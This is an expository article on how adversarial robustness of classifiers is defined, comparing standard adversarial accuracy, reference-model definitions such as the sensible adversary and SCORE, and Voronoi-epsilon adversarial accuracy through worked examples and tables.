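# Defining adversarial robustness from labelled data and a distance metric, without a reference model

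## Adversarial accuracy and the label of a perturbed input

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to stay correct when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. A classifier is a function $f$ that assigns every input one class from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "truck" for a photograph. Researchers train and test classifiers on a labelled data set, which is a finite collection $X$ of inputs (the data points) together with the class $c_x$ of each data point $x$. The accuracy of $f$ is the share of data points for which $f(x) = c_x$.

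*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) traces the term "adversarial example" to Szegedy and colleagues, who used it for an input that a classifier got right until a carefully chosen perturbation made it err. Biggio and colleagues observed the phenomenon independently, and people working on spam filters had studied related attacks earlier. The problem became widely known through images, where a perturbation can change a classifier's answer while the picture looks the same to a person. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) still starts from this mismatch.

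We measure how small a perturbation is with a metric $d$, a rule giving the distance between two inputs $x$ and $y$. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, list the usual metrics for inputs that are lists of $m$ numbers, such as the colour values of an image. The Euclidean or $l_2$ distance is $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2}$. The $l_\infty$ distance is the largest change in any coordinate, $\max_i |x_i - y_i|$. The $l_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute changes, and the $l_0$ distance is the number of coordinates that differ.

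The choice of $d$ matters a good deal. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If every number shifts by 8/255, the $l_\infty$ distance from the original is 8/255, about 0.03, while the $l_2$ distance is about 1.74. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats the norm and the radius as part of the robustness specification. $d$ does not have to be an $l_p$ distance, and can be a learned metric or something more complex.

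All inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ form its epsilon-ball,

$$B(x,\epsilon) = \{x' : d(x,x') \le \epsilon\}.$$

The inequality is "less than or equal to", so the ball includes its boundary. The ball is the most common choice of adversary region, the set $R(x)$ of inputs to which an attacker may move the data point $x$. But *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) allows any map from inputs to sets of permitted perturbations and gives the $l_\infty$ ball only as an example.

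### The score at the worst point

Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, define adversarial accuracy for an arbitrary adversary region. Written as a probability, their score is

$$a = \Pr_{(x,c_x)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[f(x^*) = c_x\bigr], \qquad x^* \in R(x), \quad L(x^*, c_x) = \max_{x' \in R(x)} L(x', c_x).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that produces the data, $\Pr$ is the probability that the statement in the brackets holds for a data point drawn from it, and $L(x', c_x)$ is a loss that measures how badly $f$ does at $x'$ if the right answer there is $c_x$. For each data point, one finds the input with the largest loss in the region and checks whether $f$ returns the data point's class. The score is the probability of passing this check. On a finite test set, it is the share of data points that pass.

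The formula depends on the loss being higher for every wrong answer than for every right one, a condition that Kim and colleagues added in the published version. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does not satisfy it when there are three or more classes. Suppose that at one input in $R(x)$, $f$ gives the right class a probability of 0.40 and the two other classes 0.30 each, so the answer is right and the loss is 0.92. At another input in $R(x)$, the right class gets 0.45 and a wrong class 0.55, so the answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. Maximising cross-entropy would select the first input and miss the error. With a loss that meets the condition, the point with the highest loss is an error whenever the region contains one, so adversarial accuracy reduces to the share of data points $x$ for which $f(x') = c_x$ at every $x'$ in $R(x)$.

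Standard adversarial accuracy (SAA), which many papers call robust accuracy, is the case where $R(x) = B(x,\epsilon)$. It equals ordinary accuracy at $\epsilon = 0$ and never increases as $\epsilon$ grows, because a larger ball contains the smaller one.

Nobody can check every input in a 3,072-dimensional ball. In practice, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains, evaluators run a set of strong attacks and count a data point as robust if all of them fail. The attacks may miss an error, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on SAA.

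RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, uses an ensemble of four attacks called AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it fixes the radius at 8/255 in $l_\infty$ or 0.5 in $l_2$. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model on the $l_\infty$ track has 93.6% accuracy on unperturbed images and 75.28% under attack. This means that about 18 in every hundred images are classified correctly by the model until an attack finds a point in the ball that it misclassifies.

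### Stable predictions and correct predictions

"Robust" has two common meanings, which can disagree when a classifier makes mistakes on unperturbed inputs. In one, $f$ is robust at $x$ if its prediction is the same everywhere in the ball around $x$, whether or not that prediction is correct. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, measure this with the robustness radius, which is the distance from $x$ to the closest input that $f$ puts in a different class.

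A classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite robustness radius everywhere. Only constant classifiers like this are stable at every possible input. Izza and Marques-Silva prove this for real-valued inputs by drawing a straight line between two inputs that $f$ classifies differently. The prediction switches somewhere on the line, and every ball around the switching point, however small, contains a change in prediction. A proof that the prediction is constant in the ball around a given data point remains valid whatever happens elsewhere, so their conclusion that efforts to certify robustness are futile goes too far. Wang and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that one should measure robustness at inputs drawn from the data distribution.

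The other reading requires the classifier to predict the data point's own label everywhere in the ball. Wang and colleagues use "astuteness" for the share of data on which a classifier is both correct and stable, and SAA measures the same combination. On a data set that is half horses and half trucks, a classifier that always returns "horse" scores 100% for stability and 50% for SAA.

Neither reading uses the true class of the perturbed input. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares both with a third definition that does. Here $c(x')$ denotes the true class of any input $x'$, whether or not it is in the data set.

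| Name in Diochnos and colleagues | $x'$ counts as an adversarial example when | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $f(x') \ne f(x)$ | none |
| Corrupted instance | $f(x') \ne c(x)$ | that of the data point |
| Error region | $f(x') \ne c(x')$ | that of every perturbed input |

Only the error-region definition directly requires the classifier to be wrong at $x'$. Diochnos and colleagues show when the other two are equivalent to it. The corrupted-instance definition, which SAA uses, is equivalent if $c(x') = c(x)$ for every $x'$ in the ball, a condition they call truth proximity. The prediction-change definition requires both truth proximity and that $f$ be correct at $x$. Both of these common definitions, when used as tests for error, therefore assume that the true class is constant in the ball.

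Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the assumption fails at every input. The inputs are strings of bits, the distance between two inputs is the number of bits that differ, and the true class depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping the bit in any one of those positions changes the true class, so a classifier that computes the rule exactly has an SAA of zero at $\epsilon = 1$, even though it classifies every input correctly.

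SAA can also record a success where there is an error, which happens when the true class changes inside a ball and $f$ does not change with it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes robust accuracy as a measure of stability, not correctness. It perturbs a photograph of a rose hip in several ways of equal $l_\infty$ size. The image still shows a rose hip after noise or motion blur, but another perturbation produces an image of a different class. Because the perturbations are equal in size, a ball large enough to contain the noisy and blurred images also contains the image of the other class.

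Smaller perturbations, within the benchmark radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, can also change what an image shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) took the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had succeeded against their best model. Three people and the language model GPT-4 classified the perturbed versions and judged that 727 no longer fitted the original label, because the image now showed something else or nothing recognisable. The count is rough, because the three people were members of the research team and some of the photographs were hard to make out even before the attack. But the human judges did on average 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals, which is hard to explain if the true class never changes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks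 Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports similar cases within the same limit, including a picture of a house that both the model and most human observers took for a road.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that the error-region definition is impractical because labels for the perturbed inputs are usually unavailable. A data set supplies $c_x$ at only finitely many points, and the ball around each point contains infinitely many others.

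### Two data points, one unit apart

The assumption can fail even on the data points themselves, where the labels are known. Kim and colleagues show this with an example in the plane, using Euclidean distance. The data point (1, 1) belongs to class A and (2, 1) to class B. The points are exactly one unit apart and the ball includes its edge, so when $\epsilon = 1$, each point lies in the other's ball.

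The point (1, 1) counts towards SAA only if $f$ returns A everywhere in the ball around it. That ball includes (2, 1), which is in class B, so $f$ must misclassify (2, 1). Likewise, (2, 1) counts only if $f$ returns B at (1, 1), which is in class A. A classifier that gets both points right therefore has an SAA of zero on the pair, while one that returns A for every input has an SAA of one half. Choosing between them by SAA would favour the second, even though it misclassifies half the data.

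The definition does not specify which of the two points is the original and which is the attack. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the same problem for adversarial examples in general, since the original input could be the adversarial one if the neighbour is taken as the starting point.

How bad the conflict is depends on $\epsilon$, and for this pair one can work it out in full.

| $\epsilon$ | Highest SAA of any classifier | Highest SAA of a classifier that gets both points right |
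|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| from 0.5 to just below 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 1 or more | ½ | 0 |

When the radius is below 0.5, the balls are disjoint, and $f$ can return A in one and B in the other. From 0.5 upwards, they share at least the midpoint (1.5, 1), which $f$ would have to put in both classes to be robust at both data points. Until the radius reaches 1, a classifier can still be right about both data points and robust at one of them. At 1, each ball contains the other data point, and accuracy and SAA conflict outright.

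A smaller $\epsilon$ removes the conflict but leaves larger perturbations untested. SAA applies one radius to the whole data set, so the closest pair of points from different classes limits the radius for all the others. Kim and colleagues' example also has a data point at (−2, 1), and with $\epsilon = 0.5$ SAA does not test the ring between 0.5 and 1 around it. An attacker can still use perturbations larger than the evaluator's radius. Kim and colleagues cite experiments by Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019), whose attacks fooled models with certified robustness at small radii by using perturbations that were large in norm but changed little of what the image showed.

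Suppose an attacker moves (1, 1) to (1.8, 1), with $\epsilon = 1$ and no other data points nearby. There are three possible answers to what label the perturbed input should have.

- **The original label.** The attacker started from a point in class A, so the right answer is A. This is the rule in SAA.
- **The output of a reference model.** A second classifier, whose answers count as correct, decides what (1.8, 1) is. It might be a human judge, or the Bayes classifier, which gives every input its most probable class under the true distribution.
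- **The label of the nearest data.** The closest data point to (1.8, 1) is (2, 1), at a distance of 0.2, so the right answer is B. Kim and colleagues build their own score on this rule, which needs only the labelled data and the metric.

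## Definitions that judge a classifier against a reference model

A reference model resolves the conflict between the data points (1, 1) and (2, 1). If the reference model assigns the first to class A and the second to class B, an attacker who moves one onto the other has changed the correct label, and the classifier should change its prediction too.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, turned this idea into a definition. They consider two classes and call the reference the base classifier $g$. For photographs, $g$ could be the human visual system. A perturbation $\delta$ of an input $x$ is adversarial for $f$ if its size is at most $\epsilon$ and

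$$f(x) = g(x), \qquad g(x+\delta) = g(x), \qquad f(x+\delta) \ne g(x).$$

In words, $f$ and $g$ agree at $x$, and the perturbation changes the output of $f$ but not that of $g$. If $f$ already disagrees with $g$ at $x$, the error is ordinary rather than adversarial.

The adversarial risk is the share of inputs that have such a perturbation:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon \\ g(x+\delta) = g(x)}} \ell\bigl(f(x+\delta), g(x)\bigr) - \ell\bigl(f(x), g(x)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

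Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data distribution, and $\ell$ is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 if its two arguments are equal and 1 if they differ. The difference in the brackets is 1 if the attacker can turn an agreement into a disagreement, and 0 otherwise. It is never negative, because the attacker may leave the input unchanged.

A classifier can have a low adversarial risk and still be inaccurate. Suppose $f$ returns A for every input. At (1, 1) it agrees with $g$, and the attacker may only use inputs that $g$ also puts in A, so no allowed perturbation causes an error. At (2, 1) $f$ is already wrong without a perturbation, so no perturbation counts. Its adversarial risk is therefore zero, although it misclassifies half the data. One therefore has to add the ordinary risk $R(f)$, the probability of an error on an unperturbed input. Suggala and colleagues minimise $R(f) + \lambda R_{\text{adv}}(f)$,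 where $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight given to robustness.

### One optimum for accuracy and robustness

Several papers had argued that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. Suggala and colleagues attribute this conflict to the assumption that the label stays fixed in the ball, and their Theorem 1 shows that it disappears under the new definition. If $g$ is a Bayes classifier and $f$ may be any measurable function, then every minimiser of $R + \lambda R_{\text{adv}}$ is a Bayes classifier, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

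The proof for the 0-1 loss takes a classifier $f$ that differs from $g$ on a set of inputs with positive probability. On that set $g$ returns the more probable class and $f$ the less probable one, so $R(f) > R(g)$. (The theorem assumes that exact ties have probability zero.) The adversarial risk of $g$ measured against itself is zero, since its output cannot both stay the same and change at the same input, and the adversarial risk of $f$ is at least zero. The sum of the two terms is therefore strictly larger for $f$ than for $g$, so $f$ cannot be a minimiser.

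The same result holds for the logistic loss, a smooth loss that can be used for training, provided that the probability of the more likely class exceeds one half by some fixed amount almost everywhere. That proof shows that if a minimiser were not a Bayes classifier, moving its score slightly towards $g$ wherever the score is too low would reduce the combined risk.

The 0-1 argument works for any penalty that is zero at $g$ and never negative. The theorem therefore shows that this definition, unlike SAA, never penalizes accuracy, but it does not estimate how robust a trained network will be. SAA has the same optimum if the Bayes classifier is constant within $\epsilon$ of almost every input, a margin condition that depends on how far apart the classes are.

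Suggala and colleagues see a need for adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs) even when there is only one Bayes classifier. Taken literally, Theorem 1 implies that it is unnecessary in that case, because minimising $R$ alone would find the Bayes classifier. But training uses finite data and a limited family of functions, so it stops at a classifier that is only close to optimal, and such a classifier can have near-optimal accuracy while being very far from optimal in robustness.

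Their example has two classes with opposite means and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The means differ in only a few coordinates. For illustration, suppose the squared length of the mean is 9 and there are 10,000 additional coordinates that carry no information. The Bayes classifier ignores these. Suppose a linear classifier has the right weights on the useful coordinates and a stray weight of 0.01, positive or negative, on each useless one. The stray weights add a little noise to the score, which raises the error rate from about 0.1% to 0.2%. But an attacker who shifts each useless coordinate by 0.18, less than a fifth of its normal noise, moves the score by 0.18 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 18. The typical score is 9, so almost every answer flips. All of these perturbations are adversarial because $g$ does not use those coordinates and keeps its answer. In the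 general theorem, the loss of accuracy is at most 0.02 and the adversarial risk is at least 0.95.

The problem is worse when the useless coordinates are always zero in the data. The weights on them then have no effect on accuracy, so there are many Bayes classifiers, and no amount of data can distinguish them. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, leaves these weights at their random starting values. Suggala and colleagues prove that the adversarial risk is again at least 0.95, this time with no loss of accuracy. Adversarial training could help because it tests the classifier at inputs outside the data.

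### The sensible adversary

Kim and Wang (2022), in *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, restrict the attacker in a similar way, for any number of classes. Their reference is the Bayes classifier, written $f^B$. For a data point $x$ with label $y$, the sensible adversary chooses

$$\tilde{x} = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } f^B(x) \ne y, \\ \text{the } z \text{ with the highest loss } \ell(f(z), y) \text{ among } \|z - x\| \le \epsilon,\ f^B(z) = y & \text{if } f^B(x) = y. \end{cases}$$

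The attacker cannot cross the boundary of the Bayes classifier and does not change any data point that the Bayes classifier gets wrong. The sensible risk is the probability that $f(\tilde{x}) \ne y$. Unlike the adversarial risk of Suggala and colleagues, it includes ordinary errors, so the classifier that always returns A now has a risk of one half on the pair of points instead of a perfect result.

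The two definitions are closely related. In the proof of their main theorem, Kim and Wang split the sensible risk into the ordinary risk and a second term. The second term is the adversarial risk of Suggala and colleagues with $g = f^B$, but with each input weighted by the probability that its label matches the Bayes answer. If the labels contain no noise, the weights are all 1 and the sensible risk equals $R + R_{\text{adv}}$. It follows that the Bayes classifier minimises the sensible risk, and Kim and Wang show that it is the only minimiser.

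They illustrate the difference from the ordinary ball with a unit square. Inputs of class 0 are spread evenly over the left half and inputs of class 1 over the right half. Class 1 has probability $p > 0.5$, and $\epsilon$ is below 0.25. The Bayes classifier has its boundary at $x_1 = 0.5$ and makes no errors.

Under SAA it still fails at every data point within $\epsilon$ of the boundary. The strip on the left contains a share $2(1-p)\epsilon$ of the data and the strip on the right $2p\epsilon$, so the failures come to $2\epsilon$. Now shift the boundary to the left by $s$. The right-hand strip of failures shrinks to $2p(\epsilon - s)$, the left-hand one grows to $2(1-p)(\epsilon + s)$, and the sum is

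$$2\epsilon - (4p - 2)s.$$

Since $p > 0.5$, this falls until $s = \epsilon$, when no errors remain on the right. The classifier with the best SAA therefore has its boundary at $0.5 - \epsilon$. It misclassifies every input between $0.5 - \epsilon$ and $0.5$, which lowers its accuracy by $2(1-p)\epsilon$.

With $p = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the numbers are as follows.

| Boundary at $x_1$ = | Accuracy | SAA | Correct under the sensible adversary |
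|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Bayes) | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.4 (best SAA) | 92% | 84% | 84% |

The shift raises SAA by 4 points and lowers accuracy by 8. With $p = 0.9$, it raises SAA by 16 points and lowers accuracy by only 2, because the errors fall on the rare class. The shift would be undesirable if the rare class were malignant tumours.

The classifier with the boundary at 0.4 is also fragile at inputs where the Bayes classifier is robust. For inputs between 0.3 and 0.4, the whole ball lies in class 0 and the Bayes classifier is right throughout, but an attacker can push the input over the shifted boundary. Kim and Wang prove more generally that no classifier has a higher SAA than the Bayes classifier among inputs more than $\epsilon$ from the Bayes boundary. The drawback of sensible robustness is confined to the strip near the boundary, where they describe the remaining vulnerability as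 "reasonable gullibility".

A second version of the square shows what a reference contributes when data are sparse. The data now come only from nine small squares, which cover a quarter of the area. A classifier can be perfect on these and wrong everywhere else, for an error rate of 75% over the full square. A classifier that minimises the sensible risk must also be right within a distance $\epsilon$ of each small square. Its worst-case error rate over the full square is about 44% at $\epsilon = 1/24$ and zero at $\epsilon = 1/12$, where the enlarged squares cover everything. This improvement comes from the reference, because the sensible adversary uses $f^B$ in the gaps between the small squares, where the data contain no labels.

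### The true class at every input

The error-region definition of Diochnos and colleagues lets the attacker move an input across a class boundary and requires the classifier to be right on the other side. Gourdeau and colleagues call this definition "exact in the ball" and contrast it with "constant in the ball", the definition behind SAA. The exact-in-the-ball risk is the probability that the ball around an input contains a point where $f$ is wrong.

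This is a stricter test than the sensible adversary. In the unit square, the classifier with the boundary at 0.4 is wrong between 0.4 and 0.5, and an attacker can reach that strip from anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6, so 72% of the data are safe, compared with 84% under the sensible adversary. On the pair of points, the classifier that always returns A has an exact-in-the-ball risk of 1, because an attacker at (1, 1) can move to (2, 1), where the classifier is wrong. Diochnos and colleagues place the definition of Suggala and colleagues between the two kinds. They call it a "strong" version because it requires $f(x')$ to differ from the true classes of both $x$ and $x'$.

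The true function has zero risk in the exact sense, but it may not be the best classifier in the constant sense. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) proves this for conjunctions, which are rules of the form "class 1 if these particular bits are all 1". Suppose the rule uses three bits, all strings are equally likely, and the attacker can flip one bit. The attacker can change the rule's answer if the three bits are 111 or if exactly one of them is 0. These are four of the eight cases, so the true rule has an SAA of 50%. A classifier that always returns class 0 fails only at 111, so its SAA is 87.5%.

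The choice of definition can also change a classifier's measured robustness by an order of magnitude. Diochnos and colleagues calculated how many bits an attacker has to flip on average when both the learned rule and the true rule are conjunctions. When the learned rule uses 100 bits and the true rule uses only three of them, changing the prediction takes about 50 flips, but reaching an input where the two rules disagree takes at most four. Most random strings belong to class 0 under both rules. Setting the three relevant bits to 1 changes the true class to 1, but the learned rule still returns 0, so a test that only checks for changes in the prediction would miss the error.

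Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact definition because they want the attacker's power to come from real disagreements between the classifier and the truth. But labelled data alone are not enough to determine whether a classifier meets this definition. Suppose that the first two bits are equal in every string that occurs in the data. The rules "the class is the first bit" and "the class is the second bit" then both fit every labelled example, however many there are, but they disagree once an attacker flips one of those two bits. Any classifier is wrong on the resulting string under one of the rules, so its exact-in-the-ball risk is at least one half under at least one of them. For strings of bits, Gourdeau and colleagues show more generally that no non-trivial class of rules is efficiently learnable in the exact sense for all data distributions, even against an attacker who flips a single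 bit.

Gourdeau considers a learner that can ask for the true class of inputs near its training data. To learn conjunctions on uniformly distributed strings, it still needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of bits the attacker may flip. It helps if the learner can also propose a classifier and ask an oracle whether it agrees with the truth everywhere within some radius of a data point, receiving a counterexample if it does not. Gourdeau obtains learning algorithms that work for any distribution when this radius equals the attacker's, but for a wide range of rules no such algorithm exists when it is smaller. A reference that covers only part of the adversary region can therefore be insufficient for robust learning.

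### A true distribution in place of a true class

The exact-in-the-ball definition assumes that every input has one right class, but inputs often don't. For example, a blurred handwritten digit may be a 1 in some cases and a 7 in others. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* addresses this problem.

According to this 2024 paper, it is harder for a classifier to be correct at every point in the ball than to be correct at the centre and predict the same class throughout, particularly when the distribution leaves the class uncertain.

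Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, therefore compare probabilities. Let $p_d(y|x)$ be the true probability of class $y$ at $x$, and $p_\theta(y|x)$ the probability that the model gives it. The usual robust error and their replacement, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), are

$$R_{\text{Madry}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_d(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_d(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\bigr)\Bigr].$$

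KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The formulas differ only in where they evaluate the true distribution. If the true probability of "horse" is 0.9 at $x$ and 0.7 at a neighbour $x'$, the first formula penalises a model for returning 0.7 at $x'$, while the second penalises any other value there. The true distribution therefore minimises SCORE, but in general it does not minimise the usual robust error.

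Nobody can compute SCORE on real data, because it contains $p_d(y|x')$ at inputs that nobody has labelled. Pang and colleagues get around this with a bound. Replace KL with a distance $D$ that satisfies the triangle inequality, and let

$$C = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{x' \in B(x)} D\bigl(p_d(y|x), p_d(y|x')\bigr)\Bigr],$$

which measures how much the truth itself varies in the ball. Going from the truth at $x'$ to the model at $x'$ by way of the truth at $x$ gives

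$$|R_{\text{Madry}} - C| \le R_{\text{SCORE}} \le R_{\text{Madry}} + C.$$

Early in training, lowering the usual robust error also lowers the upper bound on SCORE. Once the usual robust error is below $C$, the lower bound starts to rise, and further training makes the model smoother than the truth. In a one-dimensional example where $C$ is about 0.12, SCORE began to rise roughly when the usual robust error fell to that value. On real data $C$ is unknown, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training.

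In practice, the training loss changed from KL to squared error. For a large network on CIFAR-10, trained with a million generated images, accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 86.94% to 89.01%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 63.58% to 63.35%. This is only weak support for the definition, since squared error needs no reference model and the attacks used the original labels. Pang and colleagues justify those labels by assuming a form of truth proximity, in which the most probable class is constant in the ball even if its probability is not. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, some perturbed images no longer fitted their labels, which suggests that this assumption is only approximately true at 8/255.

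### Finding a stand-in for the reference

The Bayes classifier, the usual reference in the theorems, is undefined on some inputs that real attacks produce. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) examines where adversarial examples lie relative to the data manifold, the thin set of inputs that the data distribution can produce. In EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, certain background pixels are constant, so an attack that changes them produces an image with probability zero. Such an image has no defined most probable class, so a Bayes classifier can give it any label. The distance from the perturbed image to the manifold was about as large as the perturbation itself, so ordinary attacks left the manifold almost at a right angle. A human can still read the character, so a human reference would still provide a label.

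In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2021) studied the Bayes classifier directly by building realistic synthetic images for which it can be computed. They derived conditions under which this optimal classifier is provably robust. Convolutional networks trained on the same images were vulnerable even where the optimal classifier was robust, but support vector machines with a radial kernel, an older method that favours wide margins, learned robust classifiers. At least on those data sets, the vulnerability came from the learning method and was avoidable.

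**Human judgement.** Suggala and colleagues argue that people are a natural choice of $g$ for images, because people supplied the labels. But the definition takes a maximum over the perturbations that leave $g$ unchanged, so an attacker has to search among them, and no one can ask a person about every input in a ball. In practice, as in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, the judges see only the images that the attack has already found. Discarding the images they find changed can undercount the adversarial examples, because a new search around the same original might find a different perturbation that fools the model and leaves the object recognisable. A strong model can answer far more queries than a person, so it could act as the judge during the search, but then the attack can also look for inputs that fool the judge. Suggala and colleagues suggest a similar substitution for training,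 with a "teacher" network as the surrogate for $g$.

**Generative models.** Stutz and colleagues restrict the attack to images that a model of the right class can generate. In their definition, a perturbed image $\tilde{x}$ on the manifold is adversarial if $f(\tilde{x}) \ne y$ while $y$ is still the most probable class under the true distribution. To find such images, they train a separate encoder and decoder for each class. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, the attack changes each number by at most 0.3, and the decoder for the same class turns the list back into an image. The resulting changes look meaningful, such as an 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar.

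For one data set, the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts with random rotations and other distortions, they wrote the generating process themselves and so knew the manifold exactly. For the others, they depended on the quality of the decoders, which was visibly limited on photographs of faces. A decoder trained only on fives can also produce an image that is more probably a six, because its training included no sixes. The definition excludes such images, but the procedure does not check for them.

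Kim and Wang's training method, SENSE, uses the model being trained instead of a second model. It replaces the condition $f^B(z) = y$ with the condition that the current model gives the right class a probability above a threshold $c$, usually 0.5 or more. The attack moves the image in small steps that increase the loss. As soon as the probability falls below $c$, the attack goes back one step and stops. Images that the model already gets wrong stay as they are.

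Using the classifier as its own reference would be circular as a way of measuring robustness, because with $g = f$ the adversarial risk of Suggala and colleagues is zero for every classifier. It can work in training because the loss still rewards robustness. A data point's loss falls below $\log(1/c)$, or 0.69 for $c = 0.5$, only if the model gives the right class a probability above $c$ throughout the ball. However, the method caps the loss of the worst perturbations at that value, so it gives up the pressure they would put on training.

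For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Kim and Wang reported that SENSE had 90.96% accuracy on unperturbed images and 49.14% under a 100-step gradient attack with five random starts. TRADES, a standard method that penalises changes in the prediction, had 84.92% and 55.40% in the same test. SENSE was therefore about six points more accurate on unperturbed images and six points less accurate under attack. On a sample of 100 images, using 20 random starts lowered the robust accuracy by about two more points, so the attack was not exhaustive. The most robust model on RobustBench now exceeds these figures on both measures, even under the stronger AutoAttack.

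### What an imperfect reference does to the optimum

Each of these stand-ins will sometimes disagree with the Bayes classifier, and Theorem 1 then no longer applies. Suggala and colleagues describe the result as a tug of war in which the ordinary risk pulls the optimum towards the Bayes classifier and the adversarial risk pulls it towards $g$. The value of $\lambda$ determines which pull is stronger.

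A small error in the reference model can make the definition count a correct answer as a failure. In the unit square, again with $p = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, suppose that the reference has its boundary at 0.45 when the true one is at 0.5. The reference then misclassifies 4% of the data. Let $f$ be the true Bayes classifier, and suppose that an attacker moves an input from 0.55 to 0.48. The true class changes from 1 to 0, and $f$ correctly changes its answer. The reference wrongly stays at 1, so the definition counts this as a successful attack on $f$. An attacker can do the same with every input between 0.5 and 0.6, which is 12% of the data.

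The perfect classifier therefore has a combined risk of $0.12\lambda$. A classifier that copies the reference has an ordinary risk of 0.04 and an adversarial risk of zero. Among classifiers with a single vertical boundary, the optimal boundary switches from the true one to the reference's mistaken one when $\lambda$ exceeds one third.

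## Voronoi-epsilon adversarial accuracy: scoring by the nearest data point

Kim and colleagues propose a score that does not depend on a stand-in for the Bayes classifier. Under this score, the correct label for a perturbed input is the label of its nearest data point.

Kim and Malde wrote the first of three versions of this idea in 2020 and called their score genuine adversarial accuracy. In 2021, they and Parviainen replaced it with Voronoi-epsilon adversarial accuracy (VAA). The peer-reviewed version by Kim and colleagues appeared in January 2023. The 2020 score is awkward to use, but it is a good starting point because it uses each input only once.

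### Genuine adversarial accuracy

For a radius $\epsilon > 0$, an attacker who starts from the data point $x$ may only use inputs at a distance of exactly $\epsilon$, and only if every other data point is farther away:

$$R_{\text{gen}}(\epsilon;x) = \{x' : d(x,x') = \epsilon \text{ and } d(z,x') > \epsilon \text{ for every other data point } z\}.$$

The score is the fraction of data points for which $f$ returns the data point's label everywhere in this region, excluding data points whose region is empty. At $\epsilon = 0$, it is ordinary accuracy. Each input with a unique nearest data point is tested at only one value of $\epsilon$, its distance to that data point, and $f$ must return that data point's label. Inputs with two equally near nearest data points are never tested.

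Kim and Malde illustrate this on a number line. The data of one class, here called A, fill the interval from −2 to −1, and those of class B fill the interval from 1 to 2. Three classifiers get all of these data right:

- $f_1$ returns A below 1 and B from 1 upwards.
- $f_2$ returns A from −4 up to 0 and B everywhere else.
- $f_3$ returns A below 0 and B from 0 upwards.

The boundary of $f_3$ is halfway between the classes. The boundary of $f_1$ touches class B, so shifting the data point 1 even slightly to the left changes its predicted class. $f_2$ agrees with $f_3$ near the data but predicts B again on the far left.

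When $\epsilon$ is below 1, only four inputs are exactly $\epsilon$ away from the nearest data: $-2-\epsilon$, $-1+\epsilon$, $1-\epsilon$ and $2+\epsilon$. $f_1$ is wrong at $1-\epsilon$ and scores 0.75, while $f_2$ and $f_3$ score 1. At $\epsilon = 1$ the two inner inputs meet at 0, which is equally far from both classes, and beyond that radius each would be closer to the other class. Only $-2-\epsilon$ and $2+\epsilon$ remain. $f_1$ is right at both, so its score returns to 1. $f_2$ is wrong at $-2-\epsilon$ once $\epsilon$ exceeds 2, and its score drops to 0.5. $f_3$ scores 1 at every radius.

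(Strictly speaking, −1 and 2 are the open ends of their intervals and not data points. Kim and Malde include them anyway, because the score would otherwise test only $-2-\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$ at small radii.)

If the data are spread evenly over the two intervals, the SAA of the same classifiers is easy to work out.

| $\epsilon$ | SAA of $f_1$ | SAA of $f_2$ | SAA of $f_3$ | Genuine score of $f_1$ | Genuine score of $f_2$ | Genuine score of $f_3$ |
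|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
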